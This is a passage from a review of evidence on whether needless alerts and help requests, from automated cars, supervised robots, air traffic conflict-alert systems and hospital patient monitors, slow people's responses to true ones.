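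There is little evidence on compliance. In Wickens and Colcombe's cockpit experiments, lowering the alert threshold slowed pilots' responses when the alert had a middle level for uncertain cases. The pilots may have been sensibly checking the alerts, but the result gives no sign that the extra level keeps responses fast.

Cars can also show their uncertainty continuously. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers who saw a symbol in unclear situations intervened with more time to spare when the automation failed. *An Eye Gaze Heatmap Analysis of Uncertainty Head-Up Display Designs* (Gerber, Schroeter and colleagues, 2024) cites one experiment in which an uncertainty display raised trust and another in which it lowered trust. Lower trust may be appropriate if the car is handling the situation poorly.

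### Interrupting the video

Gerber and colleagues compared displaying uncertainty with a more forceful approach, interrupting what people were watching. In their simulator, 215 people watched short documentaries on a see-through screen during a 14-minute automated drive through a city and its suburbs. Experts had rated beforehand how uncertain each moment of the drive was. One group saw only the documentaries. A second also saw coloured bars that grew as uncertainty rose. For a third, the words "check environment" replaced the picture at uncertain moments, while the sound continued. The fourth got both.

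| Group | Average time looking at the video screen |
|---|---|
| Video only | 473 seconds |
| Bars | 512 seconds |
| Interruptions | 376 seconds |
| Bars and interruptions | 355 seconds |

The bars alone did not significantly change how long people watched the video, and if anything they watched more. Interruptions cut viewing time by about a fifth, partly because the picture kept disappearing. But the interrupted groups also looked at the screen less while the video was playing normally, so the interruptions seem to have encouraged them to check the road on their own.

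Usability ratings and memory of the documentaries didn't differ significantly between the groups. The interrupted groups were also no better at spotting the roadside signs they had to report with a button press, so looking at the road more often may not have made them much more aware of what was on it.

Gerber and colleagues measured gaze rather than takeovers, so their results don't show whether interruptions make the next takeover faster. Interruptions also work partly by removing the driver's choice, since a driver can ignore a voice that says "Please monitor" but can't keep watching a picture that has disappeared. They can therefore help when the driver is reading a novel on the car's central screen, but not when the driver is reading a paperback.

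### Explaining a request

Explanations might help by making a request that seems false seem merely unnecessary. Drivers in Lees and Lee's experiment kept braking for collision warnings when they could see what had triggered the warnings. A verbal explanation from the car, either before the drive or after a request, might have the same effect.

Advance information seems to protect trust for a short time. In one simulator experiment with 47 people, the car malfunctioned for 23 of them and stopped at the side of the motorway. Researchers had told 12 of the 23 beforehand that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could interfere with the sensors and cause such a stop. These 12 had also experienced one during practice.

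On a scale from 1 to 7, trust among the uninformed drivers fell from 5.60 to 5.13 after the malfunction, then recovered to 5.55 at the next rating. Among the informed drivers, it fell from 5.75 to 5.67. Only the first drop was statistically significant, but the analysis didn't compare the two directly. In an earlier experiment by the same team, all the drivers had practised a malfunction without learning the reason for it, and their trust still fell. This suggests the explanation mattered more than the practice.

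Explaining takeover requests afterwards had less effect. In another simulator experiment, 20 of 40 drivers learned the reason for each of three requests. They felt they understood the system better, but they didn't trust or accept it more. Their trust fell after a takeover for roadworks, perhaps because the explanation drew attention to something the car couldn't handle. The other 20 drivers didn't lose trust after any of the requests, so explanations had no loss of trust to prevent.

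Both experiments relied on ratings, and neither tested explanations of false requests. The test-track comparison between a "sensor malfunction" message and no apparent cause came closer to doing so, but found no significant difference in trust.

Taylor and colleagues measured behaviour and found that takeover times were about the same whether their robot explained everything at once or only on request. A full explanation might help maintain compliance with an inaccurate robot, but the evidence is only a handful of refusals, and drive order may account for it because the full explanation always came in the first drive. Nine of the 30 drivers never asked for more information, so many drivers may miss an explanation they have to request.

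### Which remedies preserve compliance?

The strongest evidence is for alerts with a visible reason, although it comes from collision warnings rather than takeover requests. Monitoring requests improve the takeover that follows. Drivers still look up after a few monitoring requests that lead to no takeover, but some evidence suggests that they prepare less and respond later. The evidence on interruptions concerns attention, and the evidence on spoken or written explanations consists mostly of ratings.

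None of these experiments tested a remedy directly, which would mean giving two groups the same series of needless requests, using the remedy with only one group, and then timing everyone's response to a true request. The test would need to last longer than a 14-minute drive, because a remedy that works for the first three needless requests might fail by the thirtieth.

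## Experiments with robots that ask their supervisors for help

A robot's supervisor can receive more requests in an hour than the driver of a Level 3 car might receive in several months, so a cry-wolf effect should have more chance to develop. A robot can often stop and wait for an answer, which a car on a motorway can't safely do. In experiments, requests for help have done little harm to supervisors' trust, and they may even raise it when the task looks difficult. But the researchers mostly measured trust, workload and team scores, not whether supervisors became slower or less willing to respond.

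### Trying alone or asking

In *Trust-Aware Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had students supervise a simulated robot arm on wheels. The robot took objects off grocery shelves and dropped them into a bin while the supervisor watched through live camera views. For each object, the robot either tried alone or asked for help, in which case the supervisor steered the arm with a joystick. If the robot tried alone, the supervisor could let it carry on or interrupt and do the job themselves.

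In hard scenes, an obstacle blocked the arm's direct path to the object. The robot succeeded in 75% of its own attempts in these scenes and in 97% of its attempts in easy ones. The team scored points as follows:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| The robot tries alone and succeeds | +3 |
| The robot asks for help | +1 |
| The supervisor interrupts | 0 |
| The robot tries alone and fails | −4 |

Suppose that the supervisor never interrupts and that the robot's chance of success is p. Trying alone then earns an average of 3p − 4(1 − p), or 7p − 4 points, while asking earns 1. Trying alone is better when 7p − 4 is greater than 1, or:

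p > 5/7

This break-even is about 71%, so the robot should try alone even in hard scenes. But trying earns only 1.25 points there, against 1 for asking, so interruptions can make asking the better choice. If the supervisor interrupts a share q of the attempts, trying alone earns (1 − q)(7p − 4) points, which in a hard scene drops below 1 once q exceeds 20%.

In the first experiment, supervisors interrupted 18% of the robot's attempts in hard scenes, so trying alone was worth an average of 1.02 points. A robot designed around that average would never ask for help. But if the designers could predict when a particular supervisor was about to interrupt, the robot could earn more points by asking at those moments.

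### Trust as a hidden state

Mangalindan and colleagues made this prediction with a model of trust. They fitted it to 33 of their 39 participants, excluding those who were inattentive or didn't follow instructions. Each participant supervised the collection of 71 objects, 41 in easy scenes and 30 in hard ones. The robot asked for help at random in 10% of easy scenes and 33% of hard ones, so a typical supervisor received about four requests in easy scenes and ten in hard ones.

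The model is a hidden Markov model. It estimates the supervisor's trust, which cannot be observed directly, from their behaviour, and treats that trust as either high or low. One set of probabilities describes how likely the supervisor is to leave the robot alone, given their trust and the scene. Another describes how likely trust is to change after each kind of event. An algorithm searches for the probabilities that best explain the supervisors' choices.

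In easy scenes, supervisors hardly ever interrupted, whatever their trust. In hard scenes, they let the robot carry on 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. "Trust" in this model is therefore mostly a tendency to leave the robot alone in hard scenes. Supervisors who rated their trust higher were more likely to be in the model's high-trust state. This trust concerns the robot's skill with objects, unlike the Bayesian estimate of how many requests are true.

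The fitted model gives these chances of a change in trust:

| Event | High trust becomes low | Low trust becomes high |
|---|---|---|
| Success in an easy scene | 0% | 0% |
| Failure in an easy scene | 71% | 0% |
| Request in an easy scene | 0% | 0% |
| Success in a hard scene | 0% | 64% |
| Failure in a hard scene | 33% | 12% |
| Request in a hard scene | 0% | 13% |

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude that asking for help in hard scenes may increase trust. They suggest that a supervisor who already doubts the robot sees the request as a sign of caution. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The 13% estimate has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so the true figure could easily be zero. In the model, low trust also has a 12% chance of recovering after the robot *fails* in a hard scene, which presumably doesn't mean that failure builds trust. The table better supports the more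 modest claim that requests in hard scenes don't reduce trust.

### Needless requests in easy scenes

A request in an easy scene is the closest thing in this experiment to a false request, because the robot would almost certainly have succeeded alone and the supervisor could see nothing in its way. In their model, the researchers labeled such a request a "faulty" experience and a request in a hard scene a "reliable" one. They assumed these labels because they expected the robot to manage easy scenes by itself.

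The model estimates a separate set of probabilities for requests in easy scenes, so the label doesn't determine the result. In the fitted model, these requests don't change trust. The model therefore gives no support to the idea that needless requests are bad experiences, at least for trust in the robot's work.

It doesn't rule the idea out either. Together, the 33 supervisors received only about 135 requests in easy scenes. The standard error is 11 percentage points for supervisors with high trust and 34 for those with low trust. These data are compatible with a needless request destroying high trust one time in ten. Four such requests per person, scattered among 71 objects, may also be too few for a cry-wolf effect to develop.

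Most requests in hard scenes were also unnecessary, in that the robot would have succeeded three times out of four. The supervisors could not discover this because they did the job themselves, whereas the driver at the roadworks could see that every lane was open. The supervisors could also see the obstacle, so the request had an obvious reason, like the collision warnings that drivers in Lees and Lee's study kept braking for. Both differences would tend to protect trust.

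### Asking when trust is low

Mangalindan and colleagues used a partially observable Markov decision process to decide when the robot should ask for help. This is a method for planning when an important fact is hidden, in this case the supervisor's trust. The robot's software starts with a probability that trust is high and updates it after each object, using the probabilities in the table. Before the next object, it compares the expected points from trying alone and from asking. It includes points from later objects because either choice may change trust and so affect future interruptions.

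Under the resulting policy, the robot never asks for help in an easy scene. In a hard scene, it asks unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

That threshold is almost the same as it would be if the robot considered only the current object, so planning ahead seems to have made little difference. Trying alone is the better choice when the supervisor is at least 80% likely to allow it. With the fitted chances of 94% under high trust and 43% under low trust, that requires a probability of high trust of about 0.73. The policy works mainly by avoiding interruptions, not by using requests to build trust. Under the fitted model, trying alone in a hard scene restores low trust about 29% of the time, even allowing for failures and interruptions, compared with 13% for asking.

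Twenty new participants then worked with two versions of the robot, one that used this policy and one that ignored trust and never asked for help. The analysis included 18 of them. Each version faced 20 easy and 20 hard scenes. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it (p = 0.0007). Supervisors also rated their trust in the trust-aware robot higher, at 72 out of 100 compared with 66 for the other. Results were in the same direction for six more people whose pay really depended on the score.

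The 15-point gap is larger than the first experiment's results would predict. At the success and interruption rates in that experiment, a robot that never asked for help should average about 76 points, and one that supervisors never interrupted about 81, so better-timed requests could have gained only about five points. The rest of the gap may partly reflect differences between medians and averages, more frequent interruptions in the second experiment, or luck in how often the robot failed.

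The experiment also compared a robot that sometimes asked against one that never did. A robot that asked just as often, but at random times, would have shown whether the timing mattered. Without that comparison, the experiment supports making some requests in hard scenes but can't show how much the trust estimate contributed.

### Supervisors with something else to do

Most supervisors of real robots would have a competing task, like the driver with the novel. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) added one to the shelf experiment in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*. Eleven students had to keep a mouse cursor inside a moving ball for a total of five seconds per trial while supervising the robot. They rated their trust on an 11-point scale after every object.

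Supervisors interrupted the robot at a rate of 9.5% when they were busy with a second task, compared with 17.3% in the earlier work without one. In hard scenes, a one-point increase in engagement with the ball task affected the decision to leave the robot alone twice as much as a one-point increase in trust. Both scales run to about ten, so attention seems to have been at least as important as trust. A busy supervisor may leave a robot alone simply because they aren't watching it.

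Requests for help also made it easier to fit in the second task, because the robot stopped moving when it asked and supervisors could finish with the ball before picking up the joystick. A slow response could therefore be a sensible choice, whereas a driver who finishes reading a chapter before responding to a takeover request may run out of time.

The trust ratings give a second estimate of how requests affect trust. In the fitted model, each new trust level is 0.92 times the previous one plus an amount that depends on what just happened. That amount is 0.26 for a request in an easy scene and 0.52 for a request in a hard one. Mangalindan and Srivastava read the positive numbers as a sign that asking can raise trust. But a supervisor whose trust is at 7, close to the average, loses 0.56 points through the multiplication before the model adds anything:

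| Event | Trust afterwards, starting from 7 |
|---|---|
| Success in an easy scene | 7.20 |
| Request in a hard scene | 6.96 |
| Request in an easy scene | 6.70 |
| Failure in an easy scene | 6.06 |

For an average supervisor, a request leaves trust about the same in a hard scene and lowers it slightly in an easy one. A request raises trust only if trust was below 6.5 in a hard scene or below 3.25 in an easy one. A needless request lowers trust about a third as much as a failure does. Similarly, false requests lowered trust less than misses did in the driving experiments.

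These numbers come from only about 33 requests in easy scenes. The raw averages show the opposite pattern, with trust at 7.3 after requests in easy scenes and 6.98 after requests in hard ones. They don't adjust for how much people trusted the robot beforehand, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the exact size of the effect.

Mangalindan and Srivastava also used this model to decide when the robot should ask. The robot still never asked in easy scenes. In hard ones, it asked whenever the supervisor was doing badly at the ball task, since that suggested they were watching the robot and might interrupt. If the supervisor was doing well, it asked only when estimated trust was low. In a test with five people, the median score was 65.75, compared with 57 for a robot that always tried alone, and supervisors interrupted 16 times in total instead of 23. The test shows that the method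 runs, but five people are too few to measure its benefit.

### A walking robot that learns when to ask

In the experiments that produced the trust models, the shelf robot asked for help at random, but real robots usually follow fixed rules. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, compared such rules with a learned policy on a four-legged Boston Dynamics Spot robot as it explored an outdoor site. Under the fixed rules, the robot sent an alert if it had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or covered no new ground in 10 seconds. A robot that paused for 13 seconds and then found its own way out would have sent a needless alert.

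Jiang and colleagues trained the alternative policy by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from recorded examples which choices lead to the highest total reward. The examples came from 134 simulated missions. The reward for an alert depended on what followed:

- If the supervisor helped and the robot then covered new ground, the alert earned between 6 and 11 points.
- If the supervisor helped but the robot made no progress, it lost 1 point.
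- If nobody helped and the robot recovered alone, it lost 1 point as a needless alert.
- If nobody helped and the robot stayed stuck, it earned 1 point.

The penalty for needless alerts applies only when the supervisor ignores them. If the supervisor responds to a needless alert and the robot moves on, the alert earns at least 6 points. A conscientious supervisor could therefore hide the system's errors from the people training it. Jiang and colleagues replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 square metres more with help, so help was useful on average, although some alerts may still have been needless.

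Twenty people then supervised the real robot in three 10-minute sessions, in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rules and one with the learned policy. Throughout, they also had to check photographs of objects the robot had detected.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
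| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |
| Trust score | 3.35 | 3.73 | 3.48 |

The learned policy cut the number of alerts by more than a third, and the robot explored significantly more ground. Most of the alerts it removed were unproductive. The averages imply that alerts without a useful result fell from about nine per session under the fixed rules to about four under the learned policy, while useful alerts fell only from eight to seven.

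Supervisors' workload was also significantly lower with the learned policy than in either other session. Trust didn't differ significantly between sessions. Under the fixed rules, people received an alert about every 35 seconds, and more than half of the alerts achieved nothing, yet their trust was no lower than in the session without alerts. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the fixed rules triggered alerts for things people could see for themselves, such as a robot standing still. If so, this is another case in which seeing the reason for an alert helps maintain trust.

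Most participants in this study were novices. Jiang and colleagues compared novices with experts in a simulation, modelling both groups on data from 27 people. With simulated novices, the learned policy increased the area explored from 190 to 217 square metres and shortened the average recovery after an alert from 101 to 41 seconds. With simulated experts, the area rose from 199 to 232 square metres and recovery fell from 71 to 29 seconds. The simulated supervisors answered every alert immediately, so they couldn't have developed a cry-wolf effect.

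### Do supervisors stop responding?

Neither research programme measured whether compliance falls over repeated needless requests. In the first shelf experiment, supervisors took over every time the robot asked, so the compliance rate never varied. A cry-wolf effect would most likely have appeared as a delay in taking over, but the data included only what supervisors did, not how quickly.

Participants in Jiang and colleagues' study were free to ignore alerts, but the published figures don't separate out how often they did so. An alert counted as unsuccessful if the supervisor ignored it or if their help didn't work. Recovery time depends on both how quickly the supervisor responded and how good their help was. The figures are also averages over whole sessions, so a supervisor who answered the first ten alerts and ignored the last seven would look the same as one who ignored seven at random.

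The closest evidence comes from *Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021), which measured people's willingness to help. In this online experiment, 140 people played an IT administrator walking between rooms in a virtual office, where a mail robot asked them to lead it to a room. Depending on the group, the robot asked at between one in five encounters and every encounter. It made 1,260 requests in total.

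People gave the robot the help it needed in 29% of cases and ignored it in 45%. How often it asked made no overall difference, but mattered when people were busy. In the fitted model, a typical person with barely enough time to help did so 24% of the time if the robot asked at one in five encounters, and 11% if it asked at every encounter. A person with free time helped about half the time in either case. In the actual data, willingness to help didn't fall steadily with each increase in frequency.

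These people had no particular reason to think the requests were false, so the decline among busy people probably reflects annoyance or the burden of helping rather than disbelief. This makes a cry-wolf effect harder to detect, because a robot that makes more needless requests usually makes more requests in total. To separate disbelief from fatigue, an experiment would have to give two groups the same number of requests and vary only the share that were true. Supervisors would probably respond more often than these participants, who were bystanders with no responsibility for the robot.

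Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, propose that a robot deliberately ask its human teammates questions it doesn't need to ask, so that they stay aware of what is happening. They report strong support for the strategy from two studies with 582 people in all. Similarly, DEKRA found that drivers watched the road more after a false takeover request. But a question takes only a moment to answer, so people may tolerate many more needless questions than needless takeover requests.

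## Records of alert systems in service

Air traffic controllers and nurses can spend years working with the same alarms, many of which need no action, and in both jobs a late response can be fatal. Records of their work therefore cover long experience and real danger, which half-hour experiments leave out. But the records are weaker evidence about causes than experiments are, because a ward with many false alarms may also have sicker patients or fewer nurses, and either could slow responses. These alarms also differ from takeover requests because the controller or nurse is already in charge when one sounds.

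### Conflict alerts at five air traffic centres

Controllers at en route centres handle aircraft flying between airports and must keep them a minimum distance apart. Software projects each aircraft's path and displays a conflict alert on the radar screen if two aircraft seem about to come too close.

Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar tracks to look for a cry-wolf effect in 497 conflict alerts at five US centres. For each alert, they worked out whether it was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the controller took to respond, and whether the aircraft came too close. They found that 47% of the alerts were false.

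In Wickens and colleagues' comparison of air traffic control centres, false alerts did not appear to make controllers less responsive. Centres with more false alerts did not have more ignored or late responses to true ones, and aircraft didn't come too close more often there either. Controllers often dealt with a conflict before the alert appeared.

The controllers could act early because they had the radar picture in front of them the whole time. A controller who has been following two aircraft for several minutes can act without believing the alert, so doubts about it do less harm than they would for a driver who is reading a novel and hasn't been watching the road.

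Controllers are also experts who often know why an alert is wrong. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, give the example of two aircraft flying towards the same point from opposite directions, one of which will turn away in 12 seconds. The software doesn't account for the planned turn, so it issues an alert, but the controller can see why.

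These explanations are plausible, but comparing the five centres can't test them, because controllers at all five had radar screens, training and knowledge of the traffic.

There are also only five centres. If each counts as one data point, the correlation between false alerts and poor responses has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant, so even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected. Analysing the true alerts individually gives about 260 data points, but alerts from the same centre share airspace, staffing and habits. A well-staffed centre, for example, might respond promptly despite its false alerts.

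It is also possible that a cry-wolf effect was present at all five centres. In the first ambulance experiment, one false alert seemed to do about as much harm as two. If the effect levels off that quickly, controllers who have each seen hundreds of false alerts would respond similarly, whatever the share of false alerts at their centre. Detecting the effect would then require a comparison with a centre that had almost no false alerts.

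### Alerts that controllers didn't answer

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, commissioned the analysis by Allendoerfer and colleagues after several incidents in which controllers did not seem to respond properly to alerts. The researchers matched computer records with voice recordings for 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings, which indicate that an aircraft is too close to the ground or an obstacle. They looked for any message from the controller that addressed the problem.

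| Share of alerts with no response | En route centres | Facilities near airports |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts | 62% | 44% |
| Altitude warnings | 91% | 61% |

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimate that the same four percentages of alerts were unnecessary. The two publications describe one study.

Controllers often had a good reason not to respond. Of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts, 52% were military flights, training flights or others whose paths the controllers had arranged beforehand. Nearly a third of these alerts lasted 12 seconds or less. The researchers estimated that a controller and pilot need at least 20 seconds to recognise a problem, discuss it and begin a manoeuvre.

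Of the aircraft that did receive a response from controllers, about two thirds received it before the alert began, which made the alert redundant. Counting these cases too, Allendoerfer and colleagues estimate that as many as 87% of en route conflict alerts gave controllers no useful information.

None of these figures measures whether controllers became less responsive to alerts. The researchers classed an alert as a nuisance if the controller did nothing and no operational error, such as a breach of the minimum distance, followed. A controller who had stopped paying attention to alerts would therefore produce the same record as one who had looked at the screen and rightly decided to do nothing. Allendoerfer and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't show how nuisance alerts affected performance. They argue that nuisance alerts desensitise controllers, but they base this on research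 in other fields.

The timing of responses is equally hard to interpret. When a controller's first action came after a conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for a traffic advisory and 88 seconds for most instructions to change course, height or speed. The controllers may have been sensibly using these long delays to see how the situation developed. To find a cry-wolf effect, the researchers would have had to compare delays after many nuisance alerts with delays after few, as Wickens and colleagues did.

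The two studies may include some of the same alerts, so they may not be independent. Both cover five en route centres, and the FAA report thanks Wickens for commenting on its analyses.

A larger sample in the FAA study included 1,573 conflict alerts, and no operational error followed any of them. This suggests that such errors are uncommon, but the sample is too small to rule out rare ones. If one conflict alert in 500 led to an error, a sample of this size would still have about a 1 in 23 chance of containing no errors.

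Controllers sometimes fail to act on true alerts. The aviation news outlet AIN (2006) reported on US investigators' study of several accidents in which the software had given timely warnings but controllers hadn't issued appropriate safety alerts. In one of them, in October 2004, a Learjet hit a mountain and all five people aboard died. The accidents don't show whether earlier false alerts were the reason controllers failed to act.

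Some people have responded to nuisance alerts by silencing them. Allendoerfer and colleagues describe a facility where someone had muffled the loudspeaker for altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. According to the International Federation of Air Traffic Controllers' Associations (IFATCA, 2024), nuisance alerts have led some air traffic services to switch off their safety systems completely. A study of responses to alerts would miss this effect, because a system that is off produces no alerts.

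### When 313 of 315 alerts are false

In an extreme case from the upper airspace of West Africa, nearly all short-term conflict alerts were judged false. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined all 315 alerts from 11 months of 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed each one and judged 313 to be false. That is 99.4%, which the paper misstates as 99.9% in one place and 99.99% in others.

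In 258 of the false alerts, the system had misread its own position data. Typically, signals from the aircraft and from radar didn't match, so the system displayed one aircraft as two and warned that they were about to collide. The other 55 false alerts involved two real aircraft that were far enough apart. Some of these occurred because controllers had closed an aircraft's flight record shortly before it left their airspace, which they knew could set off an alert.

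Diack and colleagues surveyed 26 controllers about their usual reaction to the false alerts. Nineteen said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they simply suppressed the alerts because there were so many. The researchers didn't measure how often or how quickly controllers responded, and with only two true alerts in 11 months, they could hardly have measured a decline in responses to true ones.

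Using the illustrative figures from the car example, a quick check is worthwhile if more than about 0.2% of alerts are true. Here, 0.6% were true, so the 19 controllers who checked followed the better policy. The case for checking is stronger still because a collision between airliners is far worse than the harm assumed in that example.

The survey also provides slight evidence that even a few false alerts can be a burden. The whole airspace averaged fewer than one of these alerts a day, yet 19 of the 26 controllers said that the false ones increased their workload. However, the alerts often came during heavy traffic, when any interruption is unwelcome.

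### Nurses respond more slowly after many alarms

Patient monitors in adult intensive care sound about 820 alarms per patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, according to a figure cited in *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*. More than 80% of the alarms require no intervention.

Hospital researchers call an alarm "actionable" if it warrants treatment or a consultation. In *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions*, Paine, Goel and colleagues found that the actionable share ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. The rest include false alarms, such as those from a loose sensor, and unnecessary ones, such as those for a brief, harmless change in heart rate.

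The best direct evidence on response times comes from a children's hospital, where Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients for 210 hours for *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*. They timed how long a nurse took to enter the room, or look in through a door or window, after a potentially critical alarm that sounded when no clinician was in the room. They compared these times with the number of non-actionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

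| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

This is the pattern a cry-wolf effect would produce, and the delay is much larger than the second or less found in most laboratory experiments. The unmodelled data for the ward are less consistent. The median response time was 9.8 minutes in the lowest group, 11.6 in the middle one and 8.3 in the highest, but the slowest quarter of responses took at least 18, 22 and 58 minutes. After a very large number of alarms, nurses answered about half of the new ones as quickly as ever but left some for an hour, which the median alone does not show.

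The nurses' situation resembled that of the driver with the novel more than the controllers' did. A nurse outside the room couldn't see the patient, and the text message that accompanied most alarms contained only the room number and the word "monitor", which didn't help the nurse decide whether to hurry.

The two units also had different kinds of needless alarm. In intensive care, 76% of alarms were accurate but only 13% were actionable, so most of the needless alarms were accurate but required no action. On the ward, 61% of alarms were false. Responses slowed in both units, which suggests that false readings aren't the only cause. But the units differed in so many other ways, including the number of patients per nurse, that the comparison can't show which kind of alarm does more harm.

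### Too many alarms or too many false ones?

Eighty needless alarms in two hours is one every 90 seconds. Even a nurse who believed every alarm couldn't walk to the room that often and still look after other patients, so some of the delay may come from the number of alarms rather than from lost trust in them.

Bonafide and colleagues' data can't separate the two explanations. Only 1% of the ward's alarms were actionable, so the number of needless alarms nearly equaled the total. The sample was also too small to adjust for nurses' workload or patients' illnesses.

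Hospital researchers also have no agreed definition of "alarm fatigue", the term they use for slow or absent responses after many alarms, according to the review *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*. They generally treat it as a loss of sensitivity to alarms, with causes that include false alarms, poor design and confusion about what set an alarm off.

In a study summarised in Paine and colleagues' review, Voepel-Lewis and colleagues timed nurses' responses to alarms on an adult ward and examined total alarms and false alarms separately. Nurses took 57.6 seconds to respond to alarms from the quarter of patients with the most alarms, compared with 45.4 seconds for the quarter with the fewest. The number of false alarms a nurse had been exposed to had no detectable association with response time. This points to the volume of alarms as the main cause of slower responses, although the evidence comes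 from one study at one hospital. Of the 24 observational studies in the review, only this one and the one by Bonafide and colleagues related response times to earlier alarms.

An experiment in a simulated ward shows how easily the two causes can be confused. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins. Half worked with a monitor's default settings, which produced 18 alarms. The other half had settings adapted to the patient, which removed seven needless alarms and left 11. The average response rate was 69% with the default settings and 87% with the adapted ones.

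The number of alarms and the share that were needless both fell, so the experiment can't show which change helped. It also doesn't prove that anyone neglected an important alarm. Both settings included the same eight actionable alarms, and a response rate of 69% corresponds to about 12 of 18 alarms, so participants could have answered all eight and skipped some of the ten needless ones.

A larger study by Bonafide's team somewhat supports the idea that belief matters too. The researchers filmed 38 nurses and 100 children for 551 hours. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), nurses took 5.5 minutes to respond if the patient's earlier alarms had required intervention, and 10.7 minutes otherwise. This could be the reverse of a cry-wolf effect, with true alarms speeding up later responses, but nurses could also be responding faster to children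 they know are very ill.

Other results from the same study suggest that workload affects response times. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that nurses with only one patient responded faster, and that responses slowed slightly with every hour of a shift.

Nurses responded to actionable alarms in less than a minute on average, compared with about seven minutes for all alarms. Bonafide infers that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter. If so, many of the slow responses were reasonable choices about where to go first. But the definition of "actionable" may account for part of the gap, because a nurse who arrives quickly is more likely to find a problem that still needs treatment than one who arrives after ten minutes, when the reading may have returned to normal.

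Surveys link non-actionable alarms to alarm fatigue among nurses. In *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units*, the average alarm fatigue score was 27.6 when fewer than 30% of alarms were non-actionable and 35.4 when more than 70% were. These scores are self-reported and don't measure how fast nurses reach the bedside.

Newer devices haven't removed the problem. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviews studies of sensors that patients wear continuously. Of the 48 studies that dealt with alerts, 30 reported negative effects, and the review links false or non-actionable alerts to staff ignoring or disabling alarms. Shaw and colleagues didn't assess the studies' quality, and their count shows how common the complaint is without measuring the size of the effect.

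### What cars on the road can't yet tell us

No public record appears to separate necessary from unnecessary takeover requests for cars in everyday use. The share of unnecessary requests from Level 2 and Level 3 cars is therefore unknown, as is whether drivers respond more slowly as these requests accumulate over months. The closest evidence from real cars comes from the DEKRA and TU Dresden test-track studies, in which each driver received a single request.

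Crash reports can't fill this gap, because a needless request that the driver answers safely doesn't lead to a report. Investigators might establish that a driver ignored a true request, but to attribute this to the cry-wolf effect, they would also need records of the earlier requests that driver received, and the same records for similar drivers who didn't crash.

The cars' own logs would be a better starting point. Regulation 157 requires Level 3 cars to record every transition demand, with the time and a general reason. But an entry doesn't show whether the car would have coped without help, because once the driver takes over, nobody finds out what the automation would have done next.

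Researchers could estimate whether a takeover request was needed by replaying the car's sensor data in a simulation with the automation still in control, much as Jiang and colleagues replayed a robot's situations with and without help. They would then have to follow the same drivers for months and compare how they responded to true requests after different numbers of unnecessary ones. Because few Level 3 cars are on the road and each driver receives few requests, collecting enough data would require a large fleet.

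Level 2 cars are more common, but their drivers should already be watching the road. Like controllers, they can step in before any request, so an analysis of responses to requests would miss many cases in which the driver noticed the problem first.

Until such data exist, the hospital records are probably the best guide, though an imperfect one, to how people respond to an alarm when they are busy with something else. If nurses slow down mainly because they have too many alarms to answer, the finding is of little use for predicting how a driver who gets two requests a month will respond. It is much more relevant if they slow down because they no longer believe the alarms.

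### Why field records and experiments disagree

The records differ from each other as much as they differ from laboratory results. Controllers showed no cry-wolf effect, while nurses became several minutes slower to respond. Experiments on alarms and warnings mostly found effects between these extremes, such as drivers who moved aside for an ambulance four seconds later.

The most obvious difference between the controllers' and nurses' jobs is whether they can see the evidence behind an alert. In experiments by Manzey and colleagues, participants ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether an alarm was true. No field study has compared the same controllers or nurses with and without access to that evidence.

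Lees and Lee's experiment suggests that seeing what set off an unnecessary warning also helps. This explanation remains untested in air traffic control.

The evidence on experience fits less well with the idea that expertise protects controllers. In the Philadelphia study, nurses with less than a year of experience responded faster than their colleagues. They may have been more cautious, or may not yet have learned to disregard alarms. Neither this result nor Weibull and colleagues' comparison of new and experienced drivers shows how a person's responses change over years of using the same system.

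Experimenters have hardly tested the effect of real danger, for ethical reasons. A controller who ignores an alert may contribute to a collision and may have to explain the decision to investigators. Allendoerfer and colleagues found that controllers and supervisors were reluctant even to suppress nuisance alerts, because they feared blame if an error followed. This fear could keep compliance high even among people who have little trust in the alerts.

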